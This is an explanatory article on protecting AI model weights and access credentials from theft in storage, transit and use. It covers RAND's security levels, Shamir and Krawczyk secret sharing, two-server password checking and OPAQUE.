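# Protecting model weights and access credentials from interception during transfer and use

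## What has to be protected, and where it can be taken

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers hold two kinds of secret that need protection, model weights and access credentials. Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns during training, and anyone who has them and the network's design can run the model. A credential is any secret that proves a right of access, such as a password or the private key with which a company signs its software. Because both exist only as data, a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, and the owner may not notice for a long time.

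Companies have always had a commercial reason to keep their models from competitors. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), adds that if future models carry risks to national security, their theft concerns the public as well as the owner. How hard a secret is to protect depends on how machines use it. It can stay hidden from every machine involved if a machine only has to compare it with something, but hiding a secret that a machine has to compute with is much harder, or impossible.

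### A terabyte and a few dozen bytes

A weight file contains long tables of numbers, with labels that give each table its place in the network. Its size depends on how many numbers it holds and how precisely the developer stores each one. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe a move from the 32-bit and 64-bit numbers of scientific computing to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit formats. Eight bits make one byte, so a model with one trillion weights fills one terabyte at 8 bits per weight and two terabytes at 16.

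Model weights are not tied to the machine they came from, and an exact copy does whatever the original does. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only processing power and the architecture, which is the design of the network before training. In 2024, the processing power cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The architecture is far smaller than the weights and harder to keep secret, and it may be possible to infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief also escapes any monitoring and usage limits the developer imposed.

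An access key, or API key, is a string that a program sends to a service to prove that it may use it. A typical key is a few dozen bytes long, far smaller than the one-terabyte file, so a person can photograph it or accidentally paste it into the wrong chat window. If a key is stolen, the service can revoke it, which disables every copy, and give the customer a new one within minutes. Revoking the key doesn't undo anything the thief has already done with it.

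Stolen weights can't be revoked as a stolen access key can, because a copy of the model runs without being checked against anyone's list. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The defender's advantage is that weights are large and therefore slower to steal. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, an access key can be sent in less than a millionth of a second, while a terabyte of weights takes more than two hours.

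Credential theft is often a step toward stealing the model. A stolen employee credential can give an attacker direct access to the weights, or access to something else that helps them copy the model. RAND gives the example of an intruder who uses a stolen credential to reset the counters that limit a customer's queries, and can then query the model enough to train an imitation of it.

### Encryption, hashes and signatures

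Encryption uses a key to turn plaintext, meaning readable data, into a string that looks random. Only someone with the right key can reverse the process. The key is a random number, commonly 16 or 32 bytes long. A developer who encrypts a terabyte of weights with a 32-byte key therefore only has to guard those 32 bytes until someone needs to run the model. To run it in the ordinary way, a machine must have the key and decrypt the weights.

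A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint, often 32 bytes, that a public formula computes from any input without a key. The same input always gives the same hash, a slightly different input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the hash. A website can therefore store the hash *H*(*p*) of a password *p* instead of the password itself. When someone submits *p′*, the site computes *H*(*p′*) and checks whether it matches *H*(*p*).

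A thief who copies the stored hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. RAND cites figures showing that 6 percent of all passwords are among the thousand most common and 54 percent are among the ten million most common, which a computer can try quickly. Services make this harder by adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so the attacker has to repeat the guesses for every account. A long random access key is infeasible to guess, with or without a salt.

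A digital signature proves who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates the signature from the message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but doing so doesn't help them forge another. Anyone who copies the private key, however, can sign anything. Attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys, which are used to mark software as trusted on Windows computers. In the SolarWinds breach, according to RAND, attackers forged authentication tokens for Microsoft's cloud and used them to access the data of organisations that relied on it.

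### Where each secret is readable

Security engineers distinguish three states of data, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* calls at rest (on a disk), in transit (moving between machines or chips) and in use (being processed by a machine or chip). Encryption protects data well in the first two states, but data in use are normally in plaintext. How much that matters depends on who the attacker is, which may be an outsider on the network, an intruder running software on the server, an insider with legitimate access, the operator of the data centre, or someone who can open the machine.

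The weights begin in storage. If the developer has encrypted them there, a stolen disk is useless without the decryption key, so the concern is insiders who can obtain it. Stray copies are a separate problem. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI laboratories, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

The weights travel from storage over a network, and an outsider who taps an encrypted link cannot read the data. Long links that could be tapped are more common than they used to be. Guo and Tomlinson point out that developers now train single models across several data centres, which exposes internal traffic to interception between the sites.

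The first weak point is the receiving server's memory. On an ordinary machine, software decrypts the weights there before passing them to the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. An intruder with administrator rights can read that memory, as can a disloyal administrator. The data-centre operator has other routes, and Guo and Tomlinson single out the baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard that lets staff restart and repair a server remotely. It works independently of the operating system, and an attacker who takes it over can then move to the server itself.

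On the accelerator, the weights sit in fast memory next to the processor, which has to read them repeatedly as it produces its answer, often for every token. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force with members from the large laboratories, proposes keeping weights encrypted from their origin until they are inside this chip. They are still plaintext in the chip's memory during computation. The draft therefore calls for tamper protection around the memory and the computing cores, and notes that chip makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed-off part of the hardware, reduces the number of people who can read the weights during computation, but the weights are still readable to the circuits that use them.

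An access key takes a shorter path and is readable at both ends. It starts as plaintext in a configuration file or in the memory of the customer's program, crosses the network under encryption, and becomes plaintext again in the memory of the service that checks it. Many of the thefts and exposures in RAND's list happened at such endpoints, and encrypting the connection would not have prevented them. Developers had left dozens of Amazon administrator keys in public software packages, and about 5.5 of every 1,000 code contributions on GitHub contained an unprotected secret. The NotPetya malware, which caused damage estimated at more than $10 billion, extracted passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to enter other machines.

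A signing key does not have to leave the machine that signs, because only the signatures need to leave. If the key stays there, a thief can steal it only from that machine, and not from the network or the receiving server.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Most current discussion of these threats draws on RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed some thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at the weights) in nine categories. One category is credential theft, and the others include software exploits, network taps, corrupt suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them reported cases that are not public.

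The experts also scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker. They scored eight vectors as feasible only for capable states. RAND used these scores and further rounds of consultation to derive five security levels, each meant to stop a particular class of attacker. The right-hand column below lists only the few measures most closely related to storing, transferring and using weights.

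| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Encryption in transit; encryption keys in a dedicated management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central storage; access only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | Confidential computing where available; hardware limits on output rate |
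| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

These are expert judgements, not measurements, and the experts agreed less about the higher security levels. They disagreed little about SL1 and SL2, but on the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a priority. They agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

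*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends this framework to the know-how behind the models, with 44 attack vectors and a parallel set of five levels. Its comparison shows that weights are more promising to protect, because a developer can gather them on a few secured servers. A training technique is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal it in a short conversation, which encryption can't prevent.

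In 2024, RAND called SL5 impossible for the time being, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) holds that purpose-built SL5 facilities are feasible today with proven technology. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the new design covers only the running of finished models, with fixed software and very limited connections. RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also urges others to begin detailed design and prototyping, so the design is still only a plan. Thiergart and colleagues, who are aiming for 2028 or 2029, describe the opponent such a facility would face as the equivalent of a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

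### Comparing, signing and computing

Some secrets are much harder to hide than others because of what a machine has to do with them. The levels explain little of this difference, since they rank attackers.

A service only has to check whether a submitted password is correct, so it can store a hash and discard the password. A signing key has to be used in a calculation, but the calculation is small and the same every time. In one widely used family of signature schemes, the private key itself is used in only one multiplication and one addition.

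Weights, by contrast, cannot be replaced by a hash, because hashing destroys the values the network needs for its calculations. To produce one token, the network multiplies each weight it uses by a number that depends on the user's input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes about two operations per weight. A model that uses all of its trillion weights therefore performs about two trillion operations per token, or about a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) for a 500-token answer. Many large models activate only a fraction of their weights for each token, but even if that fraction is one twentieth, the same answer takes about 50 trillion operations. The developer cannot compute the results beforehand because the input changes with every request.

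Keeping the weights hidden while the model runs means carrying out all of these operations on disguised numbers, and each operation then requires more computation. If a method made every operation a thousand times slower, a signature that normally takes a tenth of a millisecond would take a tenth of a second, which few people would mind, but an answer from the model that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours.

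## Dividing a secret into shares

A developer who has encrypted a terabyte of weights still has to guard the 32-byte decryption key. If one administrator holds the key, that person can decrypt the weights alone, and so can anyone who bribes them or breaks into the computer that stores it. If the only copy of the key is lost, nobody can read the encrypted file again. Secret sharing addresses both risks by dividing the key into shares, so that a set number of shares can reconstruct it but any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

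### Split knowledge and dual control

Payment companies have the same problem with the keys that encrypt card data. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, requires split knowledge and dual control when staff handle such keys in readable form. Split knowledge means that two or more people each know one component of the key, which reveals nothing about the other components or the key itself. Dual control means that at least two people are needed to use or manage the key, and none of them can use another's password or PIN.

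A company can have dual control without split knowledge. *A Framework for Designing Cryptographic Key Management Systems* (Barker, Smid and colleagues, 2013) describes systems that perform a sensitive function only after a set number of authorised people have logged in. If such a system keeps its key in one piece, an intruder who gets around the software that checks the log-ins can find the complete key. Dividing the key among several people prevents this. According to Barker and colleagues, organisations have used split knowledge for root or master keys, which protect many other keys and whose loss would be a disaster.

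How the company divides the key matters. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a loose definition of split knowledge, in which separate people or teams each keep one part of the data so that none of them knows the whole. A key cut in half would satisfy that definition but not requirement 3.7.6 of PCI DSS, which rules out a key "simply split into two parts".

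Knowing half of a key makes the rest easier to find. A 16-byte key has 128 bits, so it has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values. A computer that tested a trillion keys per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Someone who already knows eight of the bytes has only 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities left, which the same computer could try in seven months. Knowing half of a 32-byte key would still leave 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities, too many to search. But if the company had cut that key into four equal pieces, three dishonest employees could pool theirs and find the fourth within seven months.

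PCI DSS therefore calls for components that are each as long as the key. The simplest way to make them uses an operation called XOR ("exclusive or"), which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The company generates a random string *R* as long as the key *K*, then gives *R* to one person and *K* XOR *R* to another. If *K* is 1011 and *R* is 0110, the other component is 1101, and combining 0110 with 1101 by XOR gives 1011 again.

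The person who holds 1101 learns nothing about the key from it, however much computing power they have. For each of the sixteen possible four-bit keys, exactly one random string would have produced 1101, and all sixteen strings were equally likely. This depends on *R* being random and used only once. If the company reused *R* for a second key, anyone holding both XOR results could combine them and see which bits of the two keys differ. PCI DSS requires companies either to generate the components with an approved random number generator inside a secure device or to follow a recognised standard for key shares.

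The XOR method works for any number of people. The company gives each person except the last a random string, and gives the last person the XOR of the key with all those strings. But everybody has to be present to restore the key, and it can't be restored if even one component is lost.

### Shamir's threshold scheme

A threshold scheme removes that weakness by letting any *k* of *n* shares restore the secret. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduces its scheme with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five requires a lock that none of its members can open but each of the other six scientists can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

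Shamir replaced the locks with a property of curves. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine one polynomial of degree *k* − 1 or less. The dealer, meaning the person or machine that has the secret at the start, writes the secret *D* as a number and chooses a polynomial

*q*(*x*) = *D* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>*k*−1</sub>*x*<sup>*k*−1</sup>

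in which the coefficients *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*k*−1</sub> are random. The shares are the values *q*(1), *q*(2) and so on up to *q*(*n*). The secret is *q*(0), the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Anyone with *k* shares can work out the curve and read off the secret.

The dealer does all of this modulo a prime number *p* that is larger than both *D* and *n*. If *p* is 97, for example, the dealer divides every result by 97 and keeps only the remainder, so 104 becomes 7. Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of three administrators, Ana, Ben and Carla, should be able to restore it. The threshold is two, so the polynomial is a straight line. The dealer picks a random slope between 0 and 96, say 31, which gives *f*(*x*) = 42 + 31*x*.

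| Holder | *x* | 42 + 31*x* | Share (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 73 | 73 |
| Ben | 2 | 104 | 7 |
| Carla | 3 | 135 | 38 |

Ana and Ben can restore the secret by extending the line back to 0. Its height there is twice the height at 1 minus the height at 2, so they compute 2 · 73 − 7 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. Ben and Carla compute 3 · 7 − 2 · 38 = −55, which is also 42 modulo 97. Both pairs multiply their shares by fixed numbers that depend only on who is present and add the results, and the same method works for larger thresholds.

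On her own, Ana knows only that the line passes through 73 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 73. If it were 42, the slope would be 31, and if it were 90, the slope would be 80, because 90 + 80 = 170, which is 73 modulo 97. Each of the 97 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope. Ana therefore learns nothing about the secret from her share. The same argument applies to higher thresholds, where *k* − 1 shares leave exactly one polynomial for each possible secret.

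This depends on the modular arithmetic. With ordinary whole numbers and a slope of zero or more, Ana could conclude from her share that the secret is at most 73. The dealer must also allow a slope of zero, or Ana could rule out 73. A real dealer would use a prime far larger than 97 to make guessing the secret hopeless.

Shamir argued that the scheme protects against both theft and loss at once. Keeping a key in one place risks losing it, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. With five shares and a threshold of three, the owner can still restore the key after a fire destroys two shares, even if thieves have read two of the remaining three. The dealer can issue more shares later, without changing the existing ones, by calculating more points on the same curve. The dealer can also give some people more shares than others. In Shamir's example of a company where signing a cheque takes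 three shares, the president holds three, each vice-president two and every other executive one.

George Blakley published a different threshold scheme in the same year, which Shamir described as somewhat less efficient.

### Sharing a whole file of weights

A developer could divide the weights instead of the key. Shamir advised splitting long data into short blocks and sharing each block separately. A one-terabyte file of weights contains 500 billion two-byte blocks. With a threshold of three, each block needs two fresh random coefficients, so the dealer has to generate about two terabytes of random numbers. Each share is as large as the original file. Five shares take up five terabytes, and restoring the model requires transferring three terabytes.

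No scheme with the same guarantee can make the shares smaller than the secret. Someone who is one share short cannot rule out any possible secret, and the last share must determine which one is right. That share must therefore have at least as many possible values as the secret, so it must be at least as long. *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025) credits this result to Karnin and colleagues. The limit hardly matters for a 32-byte key, since five shares take only 160 bytes in total.

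*Secret Sharing Made Short* (Krawczyk, 1993) used this difference in size to get around the limit. The dealer encrypts the file with a random key and divides only the key by Shamir's method. The dealer then turns the encrypted file into *n* fragments, any *k* of which are enough to restore it. Each holder receives one fragment and one share of the key. The fragments need no further protection in transit, but the key shares have to travel over a private channel, and Krawczyk warned that an insecure channel would compromise the whole scheme.

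The fragments come from a technique called information dispersal, which Michael Rabin had developed to keep files available when some machines fail. One version also uses polynomials. Shamir's dealer puts the secret into one coefficient and fills the others with random numbers, whereas in information dispersal every coefficient is a piece of the file. With a threshold of three, each polynomial carries three pieces of data instead of one, so each fragment is a third as long as the file. A fragment reveals something about the encrypted file because no random numbers hide it, but that is harmless as long as the encryption holds.

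Each share in Krawczyk's scheme is the size of the file divided by the threshold *k*, plus the size of the key. For a terabyte of weights with a threshold of three, each share is a third of a terabyte plus 32 bytes. Five shares take up about 1.67 terabytes in total, compared with five terabytes under Shamir's scheme.

Krawczyk's scheme is secure only against an opponent who can't break the encryption. This is a weaker guarantee than that of Shamir's scheme, which withstands even unlimited computing power because fewer shares than the threshold reveal nothing about the secret. With Krawczyk's scheme, someone who has stolen two of the three necessary shares could in principle try every possible key on the fragments until sensible data came out. Krawczyk considered this "in no way a practical limitation". Most systems that use a scheme like Shamir's encrypt the shares when they distribute them,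 or produce them with a pseudorandom generator, so they already depend on the attacker's limited computing power. His argument is convincing for model weights, because a developer who keeps them on an encrypted disk already relies on the same kind of encryption.

Krawczyk was less comfortable with ramp schemes, which shorten the shares by allowing each one below the threshold to leak a little information. The amount leaked is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to tell how useful it is to an attacker, who may be able to rule out particular secrets well before reaching the threshold. His own scheme uses a new random key for each secret. Krawczyk suggested that short shares would make it practical to divide individual messages among escrow agencies, which can read a message only if several of them cooperate. If the agencies held shares of the owner's long-term key instead, reconstructing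 it once would let them read every message encrypted with it, past or future. For the same reason, a developer would want a new key for each version of a model.

### False shares

The basic schemes assume that everyone hands over the right share. If Ben submits 8 instead of 7, he and Ana compute 2 · 73 − 8 = 138, which is 41 modulo 97, and Ana cannot detect the error. If Ben has seen her share, he can combine it with his real one and keep the correct secret for himself. Adding Carla's share would reveal the fraud, because Ana and Ben's shares give 41, Ana and Carla's give 42, and Ben and Carla's give 45, but these results don't show which pair is honest.

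One version of Krawczyk's scheme withstands false shares. The dealer signs every fragment and every key share, and the holders check the signatures before combining anything and discard any pieces that fail. If up to *t* of the *n* holders may cheat, the threshold must be higher than *t*, so that the cheaters can't restore the secret alone, and no higher than *n* − *t*, so that the honest holders can restore it without them. Both conditions can hold only if most holders are honest. For example, five holders with a threshold of three can tolerate two cheaters.

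To use signatures, the dealer needs a key pair that everyone recognises, and the holders need time stamps to stop a cheat from handing in an old share with a valid signature. Krawczyk therefore preferred a variant that replaces the signatures with hashes spread among the holders. Bellare and Rogaway (2006) later proved his protocol sound in a model that treats the hash function as perfectly random.

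A signature doesn't help if the dealer is dishonest or uses faulty software. The dealer could sign three shares that don't lie on one line, and the holders might not find out until years later, when they needed the key. Verifiable secret sharing lets them check their shares when they receive them. In one common method, the dealer publishes the coefficients disguised as powers of a public number *g*. In the example these are *g*<sup>42</sup> and *g*<sup>31</sup>, in arithmetic where exponents wrap around at 97. Ana checks that *g*<sup>73</sup> equals *g*<sup>42</sup> · *g*<sup>31</sup>. Ben checks that *g*<sup>7</sup> equals *g*<sup>42</sup> · (*g*<sup>31</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, which is true because 42 + 2 · 31 = 104, and 104 is 7 modulo 97.

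With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover 42 from *g*<sup>42</sup>. But the guarantee is again computational, and anyone who guesses the secret can test the guess against the published value, as with a hash. The method therefore suits random keys better than passwords.

### Shares stolen one at a time

A threshold of two doesn't help much if a thief has years to collect shares. The thief can copy Ana's share in January and Ben's in June without either of them noticing. Shamir pointed out that the dealer can prevent this by issuing new shares of the same secret from time to time. The dealer keeps 42 and picks a new slope, say 58, which gives shares of 3, 61 and 22. A thief who combines Ana's old share with Ben's new one gets 2 · 73 − 61 = 85 instead of 42.

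The holders can do this without restoring the secret. The new slope is 27 more than the old one, so Ana adds 27 to her share, Ben adds 54 and Carla adds 81, and the results modulo 97 are the new shares. The line 27*x* is zero at *x* = 0, so the secret stays the same. If one person chose the number 27, they could convert old shares into new ones. To avoid this, each holder can choose a random slope and send the others the matching amounts to add, so nobody knows the total.

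Renewal works only if the holders delete their old shares, because two old shares still give 42. Copies in backups are easy to overlook, and people can't delete shares they remember. The PCI Security Standards Council gives the example of a key with three components, any two of which restore it. An employee who once held component A must never receive B or C, even after handing A to somebody else.

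Krawczyk's scheme makes renewal take little work for a large model, because the holders replace only their 32-byte key shares and can leave the fragments of the encrypted file where they are. Renewal doesn't help once a thief has collected enough shares within one period. The developer then has to encrypt the weights again under a new key, and the thief can still use the old key to read any encrypted copy they have already made.

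### Putting the secret back together

The methods so far protect the secret only while it is in pieces. To decrypt a file, someone has to combine the key shares, and whoever does so has the complete key. In the December draft of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), Barker and colleagues define a split-knowledge procedure as one that combines several shares, each known to only one party, to establish a key. They note that keys mainly need to be in plaintext while a device is computing with them, and recommend doing that computation inside a cryptographic module, a device that usually has physical protection.

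Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques shows how much depends on that device. Executives carry their shares on magnetic cards, and the signing machine accepts any three cards, reconstructs the signature key, signs and destroys the key. The machine holds the whole key while it signs, so Shamir's argument that it needs no protection against inspection, because it contains no secrets, is true only between signatures. A thief who has tampered with the machine can make it save a copy of the key the first time three executives use it, and can sign alone from then on. Renewing the shares would not stop the thief, who no longer needs them.

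Companies can avoid this danger for signatures, because the holders can sign with their shares without ever putting the key together. But a server that decrypts a model for ordinary use has both the key and a terabyte of readable weights, even if three administrators had to agree before it received the key. An intruder on that server can copy the weights without approval from any of the three.

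## Checking a secret that no single machine holds

A server can check a password by storing only a salted hash of it. Two servers can together check a password that neither ever sees, so a thief who breaks into only one has nothing to test guesses against.

### Guessing from a stolen hash

A thief who copies a service's salted hashes can guess passwords offline, on their own computers, where no one counts the attempts. How long this takes depends on the number of possible passwords. Eight characters chosen at random from a set of 32 give 2<sup>40</sup> possibilities, about 1.1 trillion, and a thief testing ten billion a second could try them all in 110 seconds. A random 256-bit access key has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, which would take more than 10<sup>59</sup> years to try at the same rate, so a plain hash is enough to protect it.

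For passwords, services use deliberately slow hash functions. One that takes a hundred thousand times as long would increase the 110 seconds to about four months for each account. It protects people with common passwords much less, because the thief could still test the ten million most common ones against an account in under two minutes.

Hashing also leaves the password exposed during login, because the user sends it to the server, which has it in plaintext until it computes the hash. An intruder on the server can collect passwords as they arrive, and faulty software can write them to a log file.

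### Splitting the check between two servers

*A New Two-Server Approach for Authentication with Short Secrets* (Brainard, Juels and colleagues, 2003) addressed both problems by splitting the password with the XOR method that companies use for key components. Let *p* stand for a hash of the password and ⊕ for XOR. At registration, the user's device picks a random string *r* and sends *p* ⊕ *r* to server A and *r* to server B. Each server stores the string it receives, and neither string alone reveals anything about *p*.

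At login, the device hashes the password that the user has typed, which gives *p′*. It picks a new random string *r′* and sends *p′* ⊕ *r′* to A and *r′* to B. Each server then combines its stored string with the new one. A gets *p* ⊕ *p′* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *r′*, and B gets *r* ⊕ *r′*. If the password is right, *p* and *p′* cancel out and both servers have the same result. With four-bit strings and *p* = 1011, the check looks like this:

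| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored at registration (*r* = 0110) | 1101 | 0110 |
| Received with the right password (*r′* = 0011) | 1000 | 0011 |
| Result | 0101 | 0101 |
| Received with the wrong password 1010 (*r′* = 0011) | 1001 | 0011 |
| Result | 0100 | 0101 |

The servers now have to check whether their results match without showing them to each other. Suppose an intruder controls A and logs in with the wrong password from the table. If B sends its result, the intruder computes 0100 ⊕ 0101 = 0001, the difference between *p* and *p′*. The intruder chose *p′*, so they can then compute *p* as 1010 ⊕ 0001 = 1011. One failed login would reveal the password's hash, and the intruder could start guessing the password offline.

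Sending a hash of the result instead doesn't solve the problem, because the intruder could compute the result B would get for each candidate password, hash it and look for a match.

Brainard and colleagues therefore used a private equality test, which tells two parties whether their values are equal and nothing else. Cryptographers call this the socialist millionaires' problem, after two millionaires who want to know whether they are equally rich without revealing how rich they are. The test works with powers of a public number *g*, in arithmetic where nobody can practically recover an exponent:

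1. A converts its result into a number *u*, and B converts its result into a number *v* by the same rule.
2. A picks a secret random exponent *a* and sends *u* · *g*<sup>*a*</sup>. B picks *b* and sends *v* · *g*<sup>*b*</sup>.
3. A divides the number it has received by *u* and raises the quotient to the power *a*. B divides by *v* and raises to the power *b*.
4. The servers compare hashes of what they now have.

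If *u* and *v* are equal, the divisions leave *g*<sup>*b*</sup> and *g*<sup>*a*</sup>, and both servers end up with *g*<sup>*ab*</sup>. If *u* and *v* differ, the servers almost certainly end up with different numbers. The random exponents hide *u* and *v* during the exchange. Since B picks a new exponent every time, an intruder on A can test only one guess per run. B can count the failures and lock the account after three.

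The paper claims that someone who controls one server can do essentially no better than guess passwords through the normal login. This claim rests on the standard assumption that the underlying arithmetic problem is hard to solve, and it treats the hash function as perfectly random. The scheme also requires little computation. The user's device performs a single XOR beyond the usual encryption, and the unoptimised prototype checked about ten passwords per second on two 500-megahertz computers.

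### What an intruder on one server can still try

An intruder who breaks into both servers can combine the stored strings and recover *p*. Brainard and colleagues therefore suggested running the servers on different operating systems, or in different organisations so that one disloyal administrator can't reach both. In their design, the service runs A and an outside security company runs B. The company knows each user only by a pseudonym, and users' devices reach B through A.

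Both choices made new attacks possible for an intruder on A. The intruder could save a user's message to B and resend it later, and B would accept it as a new login. To prevent this, the servers count successful logins, and the device binds each message to the current count with a code computed from *r′*, which A doesn't have.

The pseudonyms allowed a worse attack. An intruder on A could register thousands of invented accounts with B, each with a password from a dictionary, and replay a real user's login against them until one matched. No real account would show a failed attempt. The paper counters this by making A prove at every login that it has used the right pseudonym. The test catches a false pseudonym half the time, so the chance that 80 false ones all pass is about one in 10<sup>24</sup>.

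### RSA's commercial version

Brainard and colleagues worked at the research laboratory of the security company RSA, which introduced a product called Distributed Credential Protection at its conference in London in October 2012. Route Fifty's *Divide the password process to defend against attacks* (2012) describes two servers that compare cryptographic values, so that neither ever holds the password. This closely matches the 2003 design. RSA claimed the product was the first commercial implementation of the idea.

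The product could also re-scramble the stored data at any time, which serves the same purpose as renewing the shares of a key. With an XOR split, the two servers only need to XOR their strings with the same new random string.

An RSA manager told Dark Reading, in *RSA Adds Password-Protection Layer To Fight 'Smash-And-Grab' Attacks*, that every company should already be salting and hashing and that splitting was a further layer of defence. It is unclear what became of the product after its launch.

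### OPAQUE

Password-authenticated key exchange is another way to avoid sending the password. The user's device and the server agree on a fresh encryption key, and succeed only if the user typed the right password. *The OPAQUE Augmented Password-Authenticated Key Exchange (aPAKE) Protocol* (Bourdrez, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2025) specifies a recent example, OPAQUE. The document has the consensus of an internet research group on cryptography but is not an official internet standard.

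OPAQUE turns a weak password into a strong key with the help of a secret number *k* that only the server knows. The device has to obtain the result without revealing the password, and the server has to help without revealing *k*. They do this by blinded evaluation, which works roughly as follows:

1. The device converts the password into a number *P*, picks a random exponent *r* and sends *P*<sup>*r*</sup>.
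2. The server raises this to the power *k* and returns *P*<sup>*rk*</sup>.
3. The device removes *r* by raising the reply to the power 1/*r*, which leaves *P*<sup>*k*</sup>.

For example, take arithmetic modulo 23, using numbers whose exponents can be reduced modulo 11. Suppose the password gives *P* = 4, the device picks *r* = 3 and the server's secret is *k* = 5. The device sends 4<sup>3</sup> = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. The server returns 18<sup>5</sup>, which is 3 modulo 23. Since 3 · 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, raising a number to the power 4 undoes raising it to the power 3. The device therefore computes 3<sup>4</sup> = 81, which is 12 modulo 23, the same value as *P<sup>k</sup>* = 4<sup>5</sup>.

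The server can't determine the password from the 18. A password with *P* = 9 would have produced the same message if the device had picked *r* = 10, and for every other possible password there is also some *r* that gives 18. The device gets *P*<sup>*k*</sup> only for the password entered, and with numbers of realistic size it can't compute *k* from that.

At registration, the device puts *P*<sup>*k*</sup> through a slow hash and derives a private key from the result. It gives the server the matching public key and a small record, called the envelope, which the device needs to derive the same private key again. At login, the server returns the envelope together with its reply to the blinded password. If the password is right, the device recovers its private key and uses it to complete the key exchange. A wrong password produces a different result, so the envelope fails a built-in check. The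 server never sees the password, even at registration, so the software on the device has to check that it is long enough.

Someone who steals both *k* and the stored records from the server can guess offline, just as with a salted hash. For each candidate, the thief computes *P*<sup>*k*</sup>, applies the slow hash and tests the result against the envelope. Bourdrez and colleagues say this attack is inevitable in any such protocol with a single server. OPAQUE prevents the thief from doing the work in advance, because *k* acts as a salt that stays secret until the theft. The slow hash runs on the user's device, so the service can make it only as slow as its customers' weakest phone can handle.

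A threshold variant divides *k* into shares with Shamir's method, so that *k* cannot be stolen from any single server. In the example, the line 5 + 4*x* modulo 11 gives three servers the shares 9, 2 and 6, and any two servers can help the device. The first server receives 18 and returns 18<sup>9</sup>, which is 12 modulo 23. The second returns 18<sup>2</sup>, which is 2. Doubling the first share and subtracting the second would give *k*. Since the shares are exponents in the replies, the equivalent step is to square the first reply and divide by the second, which gives 144 / 2 = 72, or 3 modulo 23. A single server holding all of *k* would have sent the same reply, but here *k* is never reassembled.

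A thief then needs enough shares to reach the threshold before they can guess offline. If the share holders are separate from the login server, the thief also has to steal the login server's records. The specification mentions this variant but doesn't define it, so a service that wants it has to use another design.

### Attacks that these checks do not stop

The blog post *RSA Distributed Credential Protection* (2012) found RSA's use of secret splitting interesting but called it "a solution to the wrong security problem". Attackers can also steal a password without breaching the server. The user still types it in plaintext, and malicious software on the user's device can record the keystrokes before the device splits or blinds the password.

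A clean device doesn't help if it runs login software from a compromised server. In Brainard and colleagues' prototype, server A supplied the program that split the password, so an intruder on A could replace it with one that kept a copy of the password. They pointed out that anyone can inspect the program, and that the company running B could log in from time to time to check it. But an intruder who sent the altered program only to a few chosen users might escape these checks.

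In a relayed login, the attacker lures the user to a copy of the real login page and passes everything the user types to the real service. The servers check the password correctly and let the attacker in. If the service issues a session token, which stands in for the password until the user logs out, the attacker receives it. OPAQUE helps only if the user types the password into genuine OPAQUE software. An attacker who only relays that software's messages can't compute the resulting encryption key, but one who gets the password through a fake page can run the protocol without the user.

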